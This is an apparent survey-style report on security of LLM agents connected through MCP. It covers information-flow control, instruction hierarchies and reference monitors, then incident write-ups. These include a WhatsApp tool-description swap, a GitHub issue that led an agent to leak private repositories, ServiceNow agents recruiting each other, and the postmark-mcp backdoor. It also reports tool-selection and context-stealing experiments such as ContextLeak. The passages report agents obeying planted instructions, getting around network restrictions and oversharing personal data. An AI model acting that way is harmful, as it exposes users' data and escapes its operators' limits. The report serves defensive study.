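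Labels record everything that could have influenced an output, which is usually far more than what did. Label explosion therefore does not mean that every secret in the context leaks or that every web page takes control. But without better evidence of what influenced the output, a host cannot know whether relaxing the labels is safe.

Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but with MCP, outside companies write many of them. If a host labelled the travel agency's description as untrusted, the context would be untrusted before the user typed anything, and the second rule would block every booking.

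### Counting the possible influences

Suppose the travel assistant gains a hotel search tool in addition to its calendar, mailbox, web search and flight booking tools. If all five share a context, text from any one can influence how the model uses the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs. The order matters because an email that changes a booking is a different problem from a booking result that changes how the assistant uses the mailbox. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, so a sixth tool would raise the number from 20 to 30.

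If the assistant called each of its five tools once, tool results alone would produce only 10 of the 20 pairs, because each result could affect only later calls. The other 10 come from tool descriptions. A model that reads all five descriptions at the start can be influenced by any of them in every call.

Now suppose the host isolates the five tools and a reviewer approves four channels. The calendar and the mailbox may each pass dates to the booking tool, web search may pass it fares, and the booking tool may write the confirmed flight into the calendar. Channels can form chains, so a false date in an email could still reach the calendar through a booking. With these chains included, 6 of the 20 pairs remain: the four approved channels, plus mailbox to calendar and web search to calendar. The hotel tool has no channel, so it can't affect the other tools. A sixth tool would add no pairs until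 someone approved a channel for it.

The comparison depends on what each channel accepts as well as on the number of channels, because a channel limited to dates is safer than one that accepts free text, as with the agencies' separate reading agent. Not all of the 20 influences are dangerous. Some, such as using the conference dates from an email to choose a flight, are the reason for having an assistant.

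### A formal definition of leakage

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define cross-context information leakage as a flow that the system's permissions do not allow. With *D* standing for the set of destinations, an action leaks information when

∃ *s* ∈ ℒ(*x*), ∃ *s′* ∈ *D* : (*s*, *s′*) ∉ **R**

- *x* is the information that the action sends, for example in a reply or in the input to a tool.
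- ℒ(*x*) is the set of sources from which *x* came, and *s* is one of them.
- *D* is the set of people or systems that receive *x*, and *s′* is one of them.
- **R** is the list of permitted flows. Each entry is an ordered pair, so permission for data to pass from one party to another does not imply permission in the other direction.
- ∃ means "there is at least one", ∈ means "belongs to" and ∉ means "does not belong to".

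An action leaks information if at least one source of that information lacks permission to pass it to at least one recipient.

The researchers apply this definition to a customer-service agent that loads User A's account balance while answering User A and later mentions it while answering User B. Here *x* is the balance, ℒ(*x*) is {User A} and *D* is {User B}. The pair (User A, User B) is not in **R**, so the reply is a leak. Giving the same figure to User A would not have been a violation. The definition requires neither an attacker nor an injected instruction.

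A host must know ℒ(*x*) to apply the test. Siu and colleagues call ℒ an oracle, an ideal function that specifies the information a check would need. They say computing it would require tracking how information flows through a neural network, which remains an open problem.

A host could fall back on the cautious labels. Suppose only User A and the bank may read A's balance, and only User B and the bank may read B's. Once both balances are in one context, only the bank may read anything the model writes, so the host would have to refuse to tell User B her own balance. If each customer had a separate context, A's balance would never enter B's context, and the host wouldn't have to work out which balance the model had used.

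The definition is less clear about cases where one user's data influences a reply to another without being disclosed. Suppose the agent sees that User A is rich and, confusing the two customers, offers User B a premium account. The reply doesn't mention A's balance, although A's data changed how the agent treated B. The test catches this only if ℒ counts influence as well as copying. Costa and colleagues limit their own guarantee to direct flows because ruling out indirect ones too would essentially require stopping an agent from using any tool that might write to a public place after it had used one that might read a secret.

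### Training models to rank instructions by source

The main reply to these arguments is that the model can learn to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which also started from a comparison with operating systems. They argued that models at the time treated every instruction as if it had full kernel privileges. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. A model would then follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it was consistent with the higher-ranked ones.

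The researchers trained a model on two kinds of example to teach it how to handle instructions of different ranks. For instructions that fit together, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

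Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state a newer version of the rule with four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*. Working down from the top, the rule keeps the responses that satisfy both:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any such response exists, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

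If the travel assistant's developer forbids bookings without confirmation and an email contains an instruction to book immediately without it, the model can't follow both, so under the rule it discards the email's instruction. But an instruction in a hotel newsletter to book two extra nights may not contradict anything the developer or the user wrote. The rule requires the model to discard that instruction only if the user's words are taken to rule out everything they don't mention. Wallace and colleagues avoid this gap by classifying unrelated instructions as conflicting.

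MCP creates another difficulty because the ranks belong to message types, not to authors. Guo and colleagues include tool definitions in the system message, which has the highest rank. That makes sense if the developer wrote the definitions, but if a host puts the travel agency's description there, a poisoned description outranks the user. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement because training gives text under a privileged label more influence.

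A few fixed ranks also can't express the differences among the sources in a real context. The user's own calendar entry and a stranger's email both arrive as tool results, so they get the same rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the host assign a rank to each instruction. Leading models of early 2026 fully solved only about 40% of the paper's test tasks, which had up to 12 ranks and no disguised attacks.

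Even a perfect ranking of whose instructions to obey would not prevent the customer-service leak, because User A's balance is a fact rather than an instruction. The ranking doesn't determine whom the agent may tell about it.

### Learned boundaries and enforced ones

Training can make a boundary hold much more often. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack a model before and after training, with bounties for successful attacks. The share of tasks on which an attack succeeded fell from 36.2% to 11.7%. After training, about 0.4% of individual attempts worked, but the attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task. This is a large gain for a user worried about stray instructions in ordinary mail, but it is less reassuring against someone who can keep sending emails until one works.

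*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation for the remaining failures. In its experiments, models relied more on the style of the text than on the tags around it to identify who was speaking.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that no amount of training can make a model separate commands from data perfectly when trusted and untrusted text reach it in one stream and it has only the content to go on. According to their theorem, for any such system there is some attacker-controlled text that the model will treat as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability, because the attacker can write anything the model might learn to recognise as trustworthy.

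The theorem makes a weak claim, that the probability of a successful attack is non-zero. A model that samples its words from a probability distribution gives almost any response some tiny chance, so the theorem would apply even if an attack worked once in a trillion attempts. The proof is also only a sketch. Bhattarai and Vu rule out a guarantee of security, but they say that training can reduce attacks and that not every system will be compromised.

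To get a guarantee, they would put the check outside the model, in a reference monitor, a small program that compares each requested action with fixed rules before it runs. The travel assistant's monitor might allow one flight booking of up to 400 euros and no hotel bookings. If the newsletter leads the model to request two hotel nights, the monitor blocks the request. Better wording in the newsletter wouldn't change the result, because the monitor never interprets the newsletter and checks only the type of booking and the price.

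*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also argues for treating the model as an untrusted component. It acknowledges that training greatly reduces successful attacks, but argues that security should not depend on training alone. Pirch and colleagues take the same position. In all of these designs, the software lets text mix in the context without an internal boundary and restricts what the model can do afterwards.

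An enforced boundary protects only what its rules cover. If the newsletter steers the assistant to a worse flight at 390 euros, the monitor will approve it. Someone also has to turn the user's wishes into exact rules, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an unsolved research problem because the wishes are in ordinary language and change during a task. The rules must also cover every route. In an incident at OpenAI that the paper discusses, agents got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software, which could make outside requests for them. An attacker can use a missed route every time until someone closes it.

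### The information that separation removes

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a calendar agent that leaks private information without any attacker. The user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting, so the agent reschedules the meeting and reveals the appointment in the email that notifies colleagues. The researchers propose a rule that event details stay private from people who aren't attending, and that anything derived from private information is at least as private.

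Taken literally, that rule also covers the meeting's new time, because the agent chose it to make room for the appointment. But the colleagues need to know the new time. Software can block the whole email, but then the agent fails at its task. The researchers therefore let users approve exceptions, and they accept some loss of autonomy and usefulness in return for guarantees.

An agent may also need to act on untrusted text. For example, it may have to learn how to use a service from the service's own web page, or follow a link it finds there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that a ban on following any instruction found in data would be too restrictive for many such tasks. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list. The agent can't plan the work until it has read the list, and it then acts on the list's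 text.

Information-flow control has two established exceptions for such cases. Declassification releases chosen secret information, and endorsement lets chosen untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose. Both depend on someone deciding correctly when to allow them. Costa and colleagues reduce the risk by limiting how much information an exception can carry. For example, a second model with no tools could read the web page on entry rules and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether the passport is valid. A malicious page could make the answer wrong, but it couldn't add a hotel to the booking. The to-do list is harder, because a yes or no can't convey what the tasks are.

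## Reported incidents and demonstrations

The design arguments show that text from one source can steer what an agent does with data from another. Since April 2025, researchers have demonstrated this in widely used products, and some companies have disclosed faults and thefts that involved real customers. The demonstrations are better documented, but the researchers attacked only accounts they had set up themselves. The incidents are better evidence of harm because they put other people's data at risk.

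### A trivia tool that redirected WhatsApp messages

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent in Cursor to two MCP servers. One was an ordinary server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the researchers and offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. Invariant Labs, in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), describes an attack with these steps:

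1. The user installs the trivia server, sees a harmless tool description and approves it.
2. The second time the trivia server starts, it supplies a different description. The host does not tell the user.
3. The new description contains instructions about the WhatsApp server's sending tool. The model is to address messages to the attacker's number and attach the chats it has already listed.
4. The user asks the agent to send someone a message. The model has both servers' descriptions in its context, and it fills in the inputs of the WhatsApp tool as the trivia server's author wanted.
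5. The WhatsApp server delivers the message to the attacker.

The agent never calls the trivia tool. Running the trivia tool's server in a sandbox would not have helped, because its code does nothing harmful. A proxy that allows only approved destinations, which the NSA recommends, would not have helped either, because the data leaves through WhatsApp.

MCP's design principles forbid one server to see into another. The trivia server never did, but the boundary between the two servers still failed because the trivia server's author wrote text that led the model to move the data.

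The user had one chance to stop the theft, because Cursor asks for confirmation before a tool call. But the dialog showed a phone number with no name and a message that appeared to read "Hi". The stolen chats were far to the right in the same field, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. A user who checked the number against a contact list would have caught the theft.

Invariant Labs writes that the attack can take the user's entire chat history "when in context". The planted description asked only for the results of an earlier chat listing, so how much the attacker gets depends on how much the agent has already loaded.

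Two days later the researchers added an experiment without a malicious server. They sent the target a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read it while listing chats and leaked the user's contacts. The wording from the first experiment failed, and the model followed the message only after the researchers disguised it as the end of one record in the list. They suspect that models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, perhaps because of training on an instruction hierarchy. A handful of tries is too few to establish that, but it fits with the practice of placing tool definitions in the highest-ranked message.

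Nobody outside the company published a replication of the attack at the time, but a second security firm soon described a similar one. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), a malicious description has no effect until the user types an everyday phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the whole conversation to the attacker.

Invariant Labs reported no fix, and the WhatsApp server had no flaw to fix. No new version of the server could have stopped the trivia tool's description from reaching the model. A flaw in the software itself is easier to fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a WhatsApp MCP server whose local interface let other programs send messages and files without logging in. Version 0.2.1 fixed this.

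The host could have exposed the swap in step 2 by comparing the new description with the approved one and asking the user to approve the change. But it would also have to prompt the user for every harmless update, and the user would still have to notice that a trivia tool has no reason to mention WhatsApp.

### A public bug report and private repositories

A month later Invariant Labs staged an attack in which every server was trustworthy. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository, which held a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for AI agents.

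Invariant Labs then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports that the agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied details from them into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. The pull request, which anyone on the internet could read, revealed the name of a private project, a plan to move to South America and the account owner's salary.

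GitHub's permissions worked correctly. The person who filed the issue had no access to the private repositories, but the agent used the owner's credentials, which gave it access to all the repositories. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* makes the same point and finds no bug in the server. GitHub separated public from private content for people logging in, but that separation was lost once the agent had both in one context.

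In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison identifies three conditions present in this case: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them would have prevented this theft. For instance, an owner could give the agent a credential that covers only the Pac-Man repository.

Invariant Labs considers such credentials too rigid for general use. It proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product enforces. The software checks the repository named in each call against the one named in earlier calls and blocks the call if they differ. This rule would have blocked the agent's first attempt to open a private repository in the demonstration. It would also block a legitimate request to copy a bug fix from a private project to a public one.

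Human approval might also have stopped the attack, because Claude Desktop asks for it before each tool call by default. The researchers say many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls, but they give no count, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports this as their suspicion.

According to Invariant Labs, GitHub can't fix the problem by patching its server, because the weakness is in how the agent as a whole combines public text with private access. The demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, which the company described as recent and highly aligned. By late 2026 that model is several generations old, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often a current model would follow the instructions in the same GitHub issue, though the access that made the theft possible does not depend on the model.

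### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can discover one another and divide up a task. In November 2025, Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, reported using this feature to read a ticket that the attacking account was not authorized to open.

Costello's test attacker could create tickets but not read other people's. In the description of a new ticket, the attacker asked any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the new one, and to look for other agents if it needed help. An administrator then gave the ticket to an agent that categorises incidents and can read and summarise tickets. ServiceNow's discovery system supplied a second agent that can also change records, and the restricted text ended up in the attacker's ticket, where the attacker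 could read it.

The attacker's text entered the first agent's context, and that agent passed the resulting request to a more powerful agent, so the attack did not require the two to share a context from the start. Both agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the job, so the rule barring the attacker from the restricted ticket did not apply. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

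Three default settings let the agents discover one another: the standard models supported discovery, agents deployed in the same place automatically joined one team, and each newly published agent was visible to the rest. Costello says administrators often don't realise this. An administrator might add the record-changing agent for one purpose and unintentionally expand what a planted ticket can do through the categorising agent. Adding a tool to a running agent creates the same problem.

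The attack also requires that the agents' tools be allowed to act without a person's approval. Costello therefore recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email. The other main recommendation is to give each team only the agents needed for one task, so that a tricked agent could recruit only from its own team.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, ServiceNow planned no change to the system. AppOmni reported no victims. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents and their safety practices, lists the case under known incidents but describes it as "risk research, not an incident report".

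### Instructions that pass between protocols

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, argues that planted instructions can also spread between agents that communicate through different protocols. The name for this pattern, protocol pivoting, appears in the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026). A draft that Mohiuddin submitted in June 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, sets out the steps. The draft, Syed (2026), *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes them roughly as follows:

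1. An agent reads content that contains a planted instruction.
2. The agent follows it and uses an MCP tool to reach one of the company's internal services.
3. The agent delegates a task to a second agent through Agent-to-Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for that purpose. The second agent extends to this task the trust it gives the first agent.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

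In October 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT reported that Mohiuddin had demonstrated such attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. The article gives technical details for only two of these. The Rapid7 flaw had a severity score of 2.7 out of 10 and was fixed in September. The Google flaw scored 8 and was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, software that connects agents to data.

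Public vulnerability records support the part about Google. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), published on 31 July, covers a flaw of the same description and severity in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of the toolbox. The flaw is a server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make someone else's server send requests to places the attacker can't reach. The toolbox checked its input but followed redirects without checking where they led. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, adds that a malicious prompt could trigger the flaw. According to iXBT, Google's fix restricts the addresses that the toolbox may contact.

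This confirms that the tool is dangerous but not that a chain of agents was deceived, because the flaw requires no second agent. OSV's severity code also marks exploitation as unreported. Mohiuddin's draft reports test results from purpose-built systems that imitated the flaws and leaves tests on production systems for later. The evidence that the organisations iXBT names suffered the full four-step attack is therefore thin.

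Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. Vervier is right about the cause, since step 1 is prompt injection by any definition and all the later steps depend on it. The ServiceNow case also counts against the new name, because an instruction there spread from one agent to another inside a single product without changing protocols.

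If the whole problem is injection, a company would naturally put its checks at the edge, where outside text first reaches an agent. Mohiuddin's pattern suggests a second check at the receiving agent, to verify that the task is allowed to trigger the requested action even when the request comes from inside. Other research gives some reason to use both. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that developers often design agents to trust their partner agents by default, and that an attacker can exploit this without any flaw in A2A. Microsoft researchers saw malicious instructions spread over several hops between agents on a shared network, collecting private data on the way. Testing any one of those agents alone would not have revealed the spread.

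INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), another July 2026 record, describes a flaw in Google's toolbox that is closer to the problem of shared context. A tool for health records accepts a web address for the next page of results and requests it with the user's credential attached, whatever the address is. Long result lists commonly include a link to the next page, so an attacker who can plant a link in the data may not need a persuasive instruction. The agent passes the link back to the tool as part of its normal work, and the tool sends the credential to the attacker. The record does not report that anyone has exploited the flaw.

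### Asana's fault between customers

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes work-planning software, released an MCP server so that AI assistants could search and change its customers' project data. For up to five weeks, a bug in the server could show one organisation's information to users in another. UpGuard (2025), a security company that published extracts from Asana's notice to customers, reports that Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code.

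A fault at Asana put customer data at risk, including projects, tasks, comments and uploaded files, limited to what each user's own permissions covered. No attacker was involved. Nudge Security reports Asana's estimate that the fault affected about 1,000 customers. Asana had no sign that anyone viewed another organisation's data, but that doesn't rule it out. It invited customers to request the logs of their MCP users, and asked them to review the data they had retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

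The boundary that failed was in Asana's server. A better model or a stricter host could not have fixed this, because the wrong data would already have arrived as the result of a legitimate call. Public accounts do not explain the bug itself, but Asana promised a full analysis to customers who asked for one.

A shared context can still make such a fault worse. Someone who opens the wrong customer's project on a website will probably recognise the mistake, but an assistant might combine three of its own organisation's tasks with one from another organisation in a fluent summary. If the assistant also saves the summary to its memory, fixing the server won't remove it. Users told to delete other people's data may be unable to find it.

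Asana was slow to describe the problem publicly. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status messages, shows that Asana called the interruption "maintenance" from 5 June. It first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it wrote to the affected customers, and restored the server a day later. Customers had to reconnect manually so that each organisation could decide whether to resume. Asana's *MCP Server* page described the product as an experimental beta, supplied "as is", in which users might encounter errors.

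### A hidden copy of every email

Postmark sends email for other companies' applications. In September 2025 someone published a package named `postmark-mcp` on npm and presented it as an MCP server for Postmark. Postmark has confirmed that the package was an impostor. The publisher released 15 clean versions, then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that sent a hidden copy of each email to an outside address.

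The security company Koi found the backdoor, a single line added to code otherwise copied from Postmark's real project. The backdoor needed no prompt injection. When the model called the tool to send an email, the server's code added a blind-copy recipient, and the model received only confirmation that the email had been sent. The user's confirmation dialog would not have shown the extra recipient, because it displays the inputs the model wrote and the server added the recipient afterward. In the WhatsApp attack, a careful user could at least have seen the wrong phone number.

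Both cases involve a change after approval, but they need different safeguards. Comparing tool descriptions would have exposed the trivia server's swap but not the backdoor in `postmark-mcp`, because the author could add it without changing the description. Installing one reviewed version and refusing automatic updates would have protected anyone who had a clean copy.

The package could steal more when an agent's context was full, although it was not itself a flaw in shared context. An agent that has read a contract, a payroll file and a password reset may draw on any of them when it writes an email. The attacker receives whatever the model includes, without needing access to the original files.

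Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day is weak. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, counted these as 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls the calculation a guess, and neither the 20% nor the number of emails is based on measurement. Downloads may also overstate the number of organisations, since one company can download a package many times.

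According to Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package*, the package first appeared on 15 September, the backdoor was added two days later, and the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. Koi's description of a tool that had become part of developers' daily routine doesn't fit these dates, since the package was only two days old when the backdoor was added. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) dates the public disclosure to 26 September, so the backdoor had been available for about nine days. Nobody has published a count of the emails stolen.

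After Koi contacted the publisher, the package disappeared from npm. That stopped new downloads but left installed copies running. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

Koi describes this as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Imitations have continued, and OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (June 2026) records a package that copied the name of an official MCP server for the Postgres database. When installed, it sent details of the user's machine to an outside address. This is much less harmful than stealing email, and such behaviour can also come from researchers testing whether people install a lookalike.

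### Who must secure the launch command

In April 2026 a dispute broke out over how MCP starts servers on a user's own machine. For a local server, the host's settings contain a command and its arguments. The host runs the command, then exchanges messages with the server through standard input and output (STDIO). Anyone who can write the settings can therefore choose which command the computer runs.

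Researchers at OX Security found that Anthropic's official developer kits run the command they are given to start an MCP server, even if it doesn't start a working one. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports that the researchers first noticed this in GPT Researcher, a research agent that let users specify their own server. A user could enter any operating-system command, and it would run before the software returned an error. The researchers say they executed commands on six companies' live services, made more than 30 disclosures to developers and obtained 10 vulnerability entries rated high or critical. They estimate that up to 200,000 servers are at risk, but this figure is not a count of break-ins.

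Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability, because changing the settings file "requires explicit user permission". Both Anthropic and the makers of LangChain, a toolkit that GPT Researcher uses, called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later revised its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to state that developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX Security answered that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover and fix a danger in the official kits.

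The two sides have different users in mind. Anthropic's reply works for a person who edits the settings on their own laptop, since that person can already run any command there, but not for a website that copies a visitor's text into the settings. In that case, the visitor gives the permission, but the command runs on the website owner's computer. Only the website's developer knows that a trust boundary lies between the visitor and that computer, which supports Anthropic's view that the developer has to guard it.

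A safer default could still prevent many mistakes. For example, the kits could refuse to start any program that the developer hasn't listed. Developers would then have to choose deliberately to accept visitors' commands. The restriction would also block legitimate local servers until developers listed them, since a local server can be almost any program. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggests a fix might break existing functions.

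This dispute concerns ordinary software, and the attack works without a model reading anything. The same disagreement appears in the cases about shared context. ServiceNow treated the recruitment of agents as a matter of configuration. Invariant Labs said GitHub could not fix the leak alone. Atlassian, another maker of workplace software, tells customers that connecting an MCP client is "a customer-elected action". Each supplier can defend its own component, but the customer who connects them is left to deal with the combination, which often nobody else has seen before it runs.

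### How many attacks the cases stand for

The demonstrations show that an attack succeeded but don't give a success rate. Invariant Labs reports that the first wording of its attack failed when the researchers moved it from a tool description to a message, but doesn't say how many attempts either version took. AppOmni also doesn't report how many trials it ran.

Researchers are also more likely to publish striking results. If they plant an issue on GitHub and the agent ignores it, they usually don't write about it. Invariant Labs, AppOmni and Koi sell products that protect against the dangers they describe, and they promote those products in the same reports. Their findings may still be true. Postmark confirmed the impostor, ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour of its agents, and Invariant Labs published the conversation in which the agent leaked the private data. But the published cases are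 a poor sample for estimating how common such attacks are.

Some successful attacks will go unreported. In a real version of the WhatsApp attack, the logs would contain a message that the user's own agent sent with the user's approval. Koi found the backdoor in `postmark-mcp` because its software flagged the new version, but it might never have noticed the same line of code in a private server. Asana took more than a month to find a fault in its own product.

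The few public cases are hard to interpret because LLM agents are used so heavily. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that Claude alone handled more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP-compatible connections in the first quarter of 2026. If one call in a million carried out an attacker's instruction, there would be more than 1,200 successful attacks a month. The public record is consistent with that many attacks or far fewer.

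Better counting would require agreement on what to count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), although the only repositories exposed belonged to a demonstration account. A total of such entries will therefore mix staged attacks with real ones. Official definitions, meanwhile, may leave out real harm. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments sent to the US standards agency NIST, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that current federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using access it was authorised to have. The procurement agent in the six agencies' scenario and the GitHub agent both caused harm this way. In the same proceeding, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked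 for a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, modelled on the existing one for software.

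## Experiments on malicious tool descriptions and untrusted text

In the WhatsApp demonstration, a tool did harm through its description alone. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often such attacks succeed by repeating them under fixed conditions.

Suppose the travel assistant discovers a new hotel tool while planning the Lisbon trip. The tool's author could have written the description to make the model choose the tool over better ones, supply more information than a hotel search needs, or use the mailbox and booking tools differently.

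### Getting a tool chosen

A model chooses between tools largely by their names and descriptions, which the tools' developers write. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how much manipulating this text could increase a tool's use. They gave six models five tools that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather, so each tool received about 20% of the calls on average. They then had a model rewrite one tool's name and description over ten rounds, with the tool's share of calls as feedback. The average share rose to 34% on Llama 3.1, the most resistant model, and to 82% on DeepSeek. On five of the six models, an unoptimised stock passage of praise drew a larger share of calls than the rewritten text.

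The attacker in that study is a tool seller who can see every competing tool and gets usage statistics from the marketplace. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, assume an attacker with much less information, who never sees the target agent, its users' requests or its exact set of tools, and who tunes the tool's description against a stand-in model. The malicious tool imitates a legitimate one and does the same job, so the user gets a normal answer while the tool's code could secretly do something harmful. With 10 tools on offer, the agent chose the malicious tool over the one it imitated in about 88% of tests, and with 20 tools in about 80%. The same descriptions also worked on four models that had played no part in the tuning, at rates from 74% to 92%, with the highest rate on GPT-5.

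These descriptions were also hard to spot. Five automatic detectors flagged at most 4.25% of them. When Dai and colleagues asked people to rank six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6), theirs averaged 4.00 and the legitimate one 4.03. Some hosts let users read a tool's description before approving a call, but this helps little if users can't tell a malicious description from a legitimate one.

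A malicious tool can also attach itself to another tool instead of competing with it. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube search tool that expects its input in an unusual format. The malicious tool is advertised as a way to prepare that input, so the agent calls it first whenever someone wants a video, and it can record or replace the search terms. The researchers built a program that generates such attacks automatically and ran it against 66 real tools for LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building agents. In at least 75% of cases, the agent called the malicious tool before or after its target. Of the tools it could attach to, the malicious tool could collect data from 72% and corrupt the data of 68%.

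### Asking for more than the task needs

A chosen tool receives whatever the model writes into its inputs, and models often share too much even when nobody is attacking. In *ArguShield*, Fu and Fu (2026) gave four models 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. In their hotel example, the agent fills in the booking and adds the guest's passport number and home address from a stored profile. The models released private values that they should have withheld or first checked with the user at an average rate of 0.81 on everyday tasks and 0.77 on tasks with stricter limits. They completed 96% of the tasks, so a test of usefulness alone would have found little wrong.

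*ToolMinimize* (2026) reports similar behaviour on 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of tool calls contained at least one unnecessary personal detail. Telling the model to protect privacy lowered the share, but even in the best case more than a third of calls still contained such details.

Loosely defined inputs make it easy for tools to receive private data. Fu and Fu cite a count of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's GPTs, of which 36.9% had at least one free-text field with a name like "notes" or "context". A hotel tool can receive a guest's medical history through a "notes" field even without a hidden instruction.

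### How ContextLeak works

Jia and colleagues study an attacker who writes the description to draw out private information on purpose. Their attack, ContextLeak, steals an agent's context if three conditions hold:

1. The agent chooses the malicious tool.
2. The model copies its context into the tool's inputs.
3. The tool's code sends those inputs to the attacker.

Research on tool-selection attacks had already covered the first condition, and research on malicious code had covered the third. ContextLeak targets the first two together and relies on earlier work for the third. It therefore measures what data a model passes to a tool, but doesn't test whether that data leaves the user's machine.

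The attacker publishes the tool on a public platform, and the user installs it by mistake. The attacker knows which agent product the user has, but not which model runs inside it, what the user has typed or which other tools are installed. However, the attacker can run a copy of the same agent and watch how it responds.

To find effective descriptions, Jia and colleagues trained a small language model by trial and error. The model proposed a tool name and description, and then the attacker's copy of the agent handled a request from a simulated user. The proposal scored higher if the agent chose the tool and copied more of the context into it. The 800 simulated users covered ten subjects, such as travel, medicine and finance, and each had three to five legitimate tools. The results come from 200 other users with different requests, conversations and sets of tools.

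The researchers targeted the user's current request, the earlier conversation and the list of installed tools, which can reveal someone's work or interests. They compared ContextLeak with eight earlier attacks, which they adapted to the same goal. One was ToolHijacker, from *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025). Another was ObliInjection, which, unlike ContextLeak, needs access to the model's internal workings.

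| Attack | User's request: chosen / match | Conversation: chosen / match | Tool list: chosen / match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextLeak | 92% / 0.99 | 89% / 0.85 | 86% / 0.68 |
| ToolHijacker | 85% / 0.74 | 83% / 0.54 | 69% / 0.37 |
| ObliInjection | 80% / 0.77 | 82% / 0.58 | 71% / 0.55 |
| ToolTweak | 20% / 0.17 | 22% / 0.18 | 20% / 0.04 |

"Chosen" is the share of users whose agent selected the malicious tool. "Match" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the tool's inputs reproduced the target text. For tool lists, it combines the share of the user's tools that appeared in the inputs with the share of names in the inputs that were correct. Match covers only the cases in which the agent chose the tool. In those cases, ContextLeak obtained 65% of a user's tools on average, which is about 56% across all users (0.86 × 0.65).

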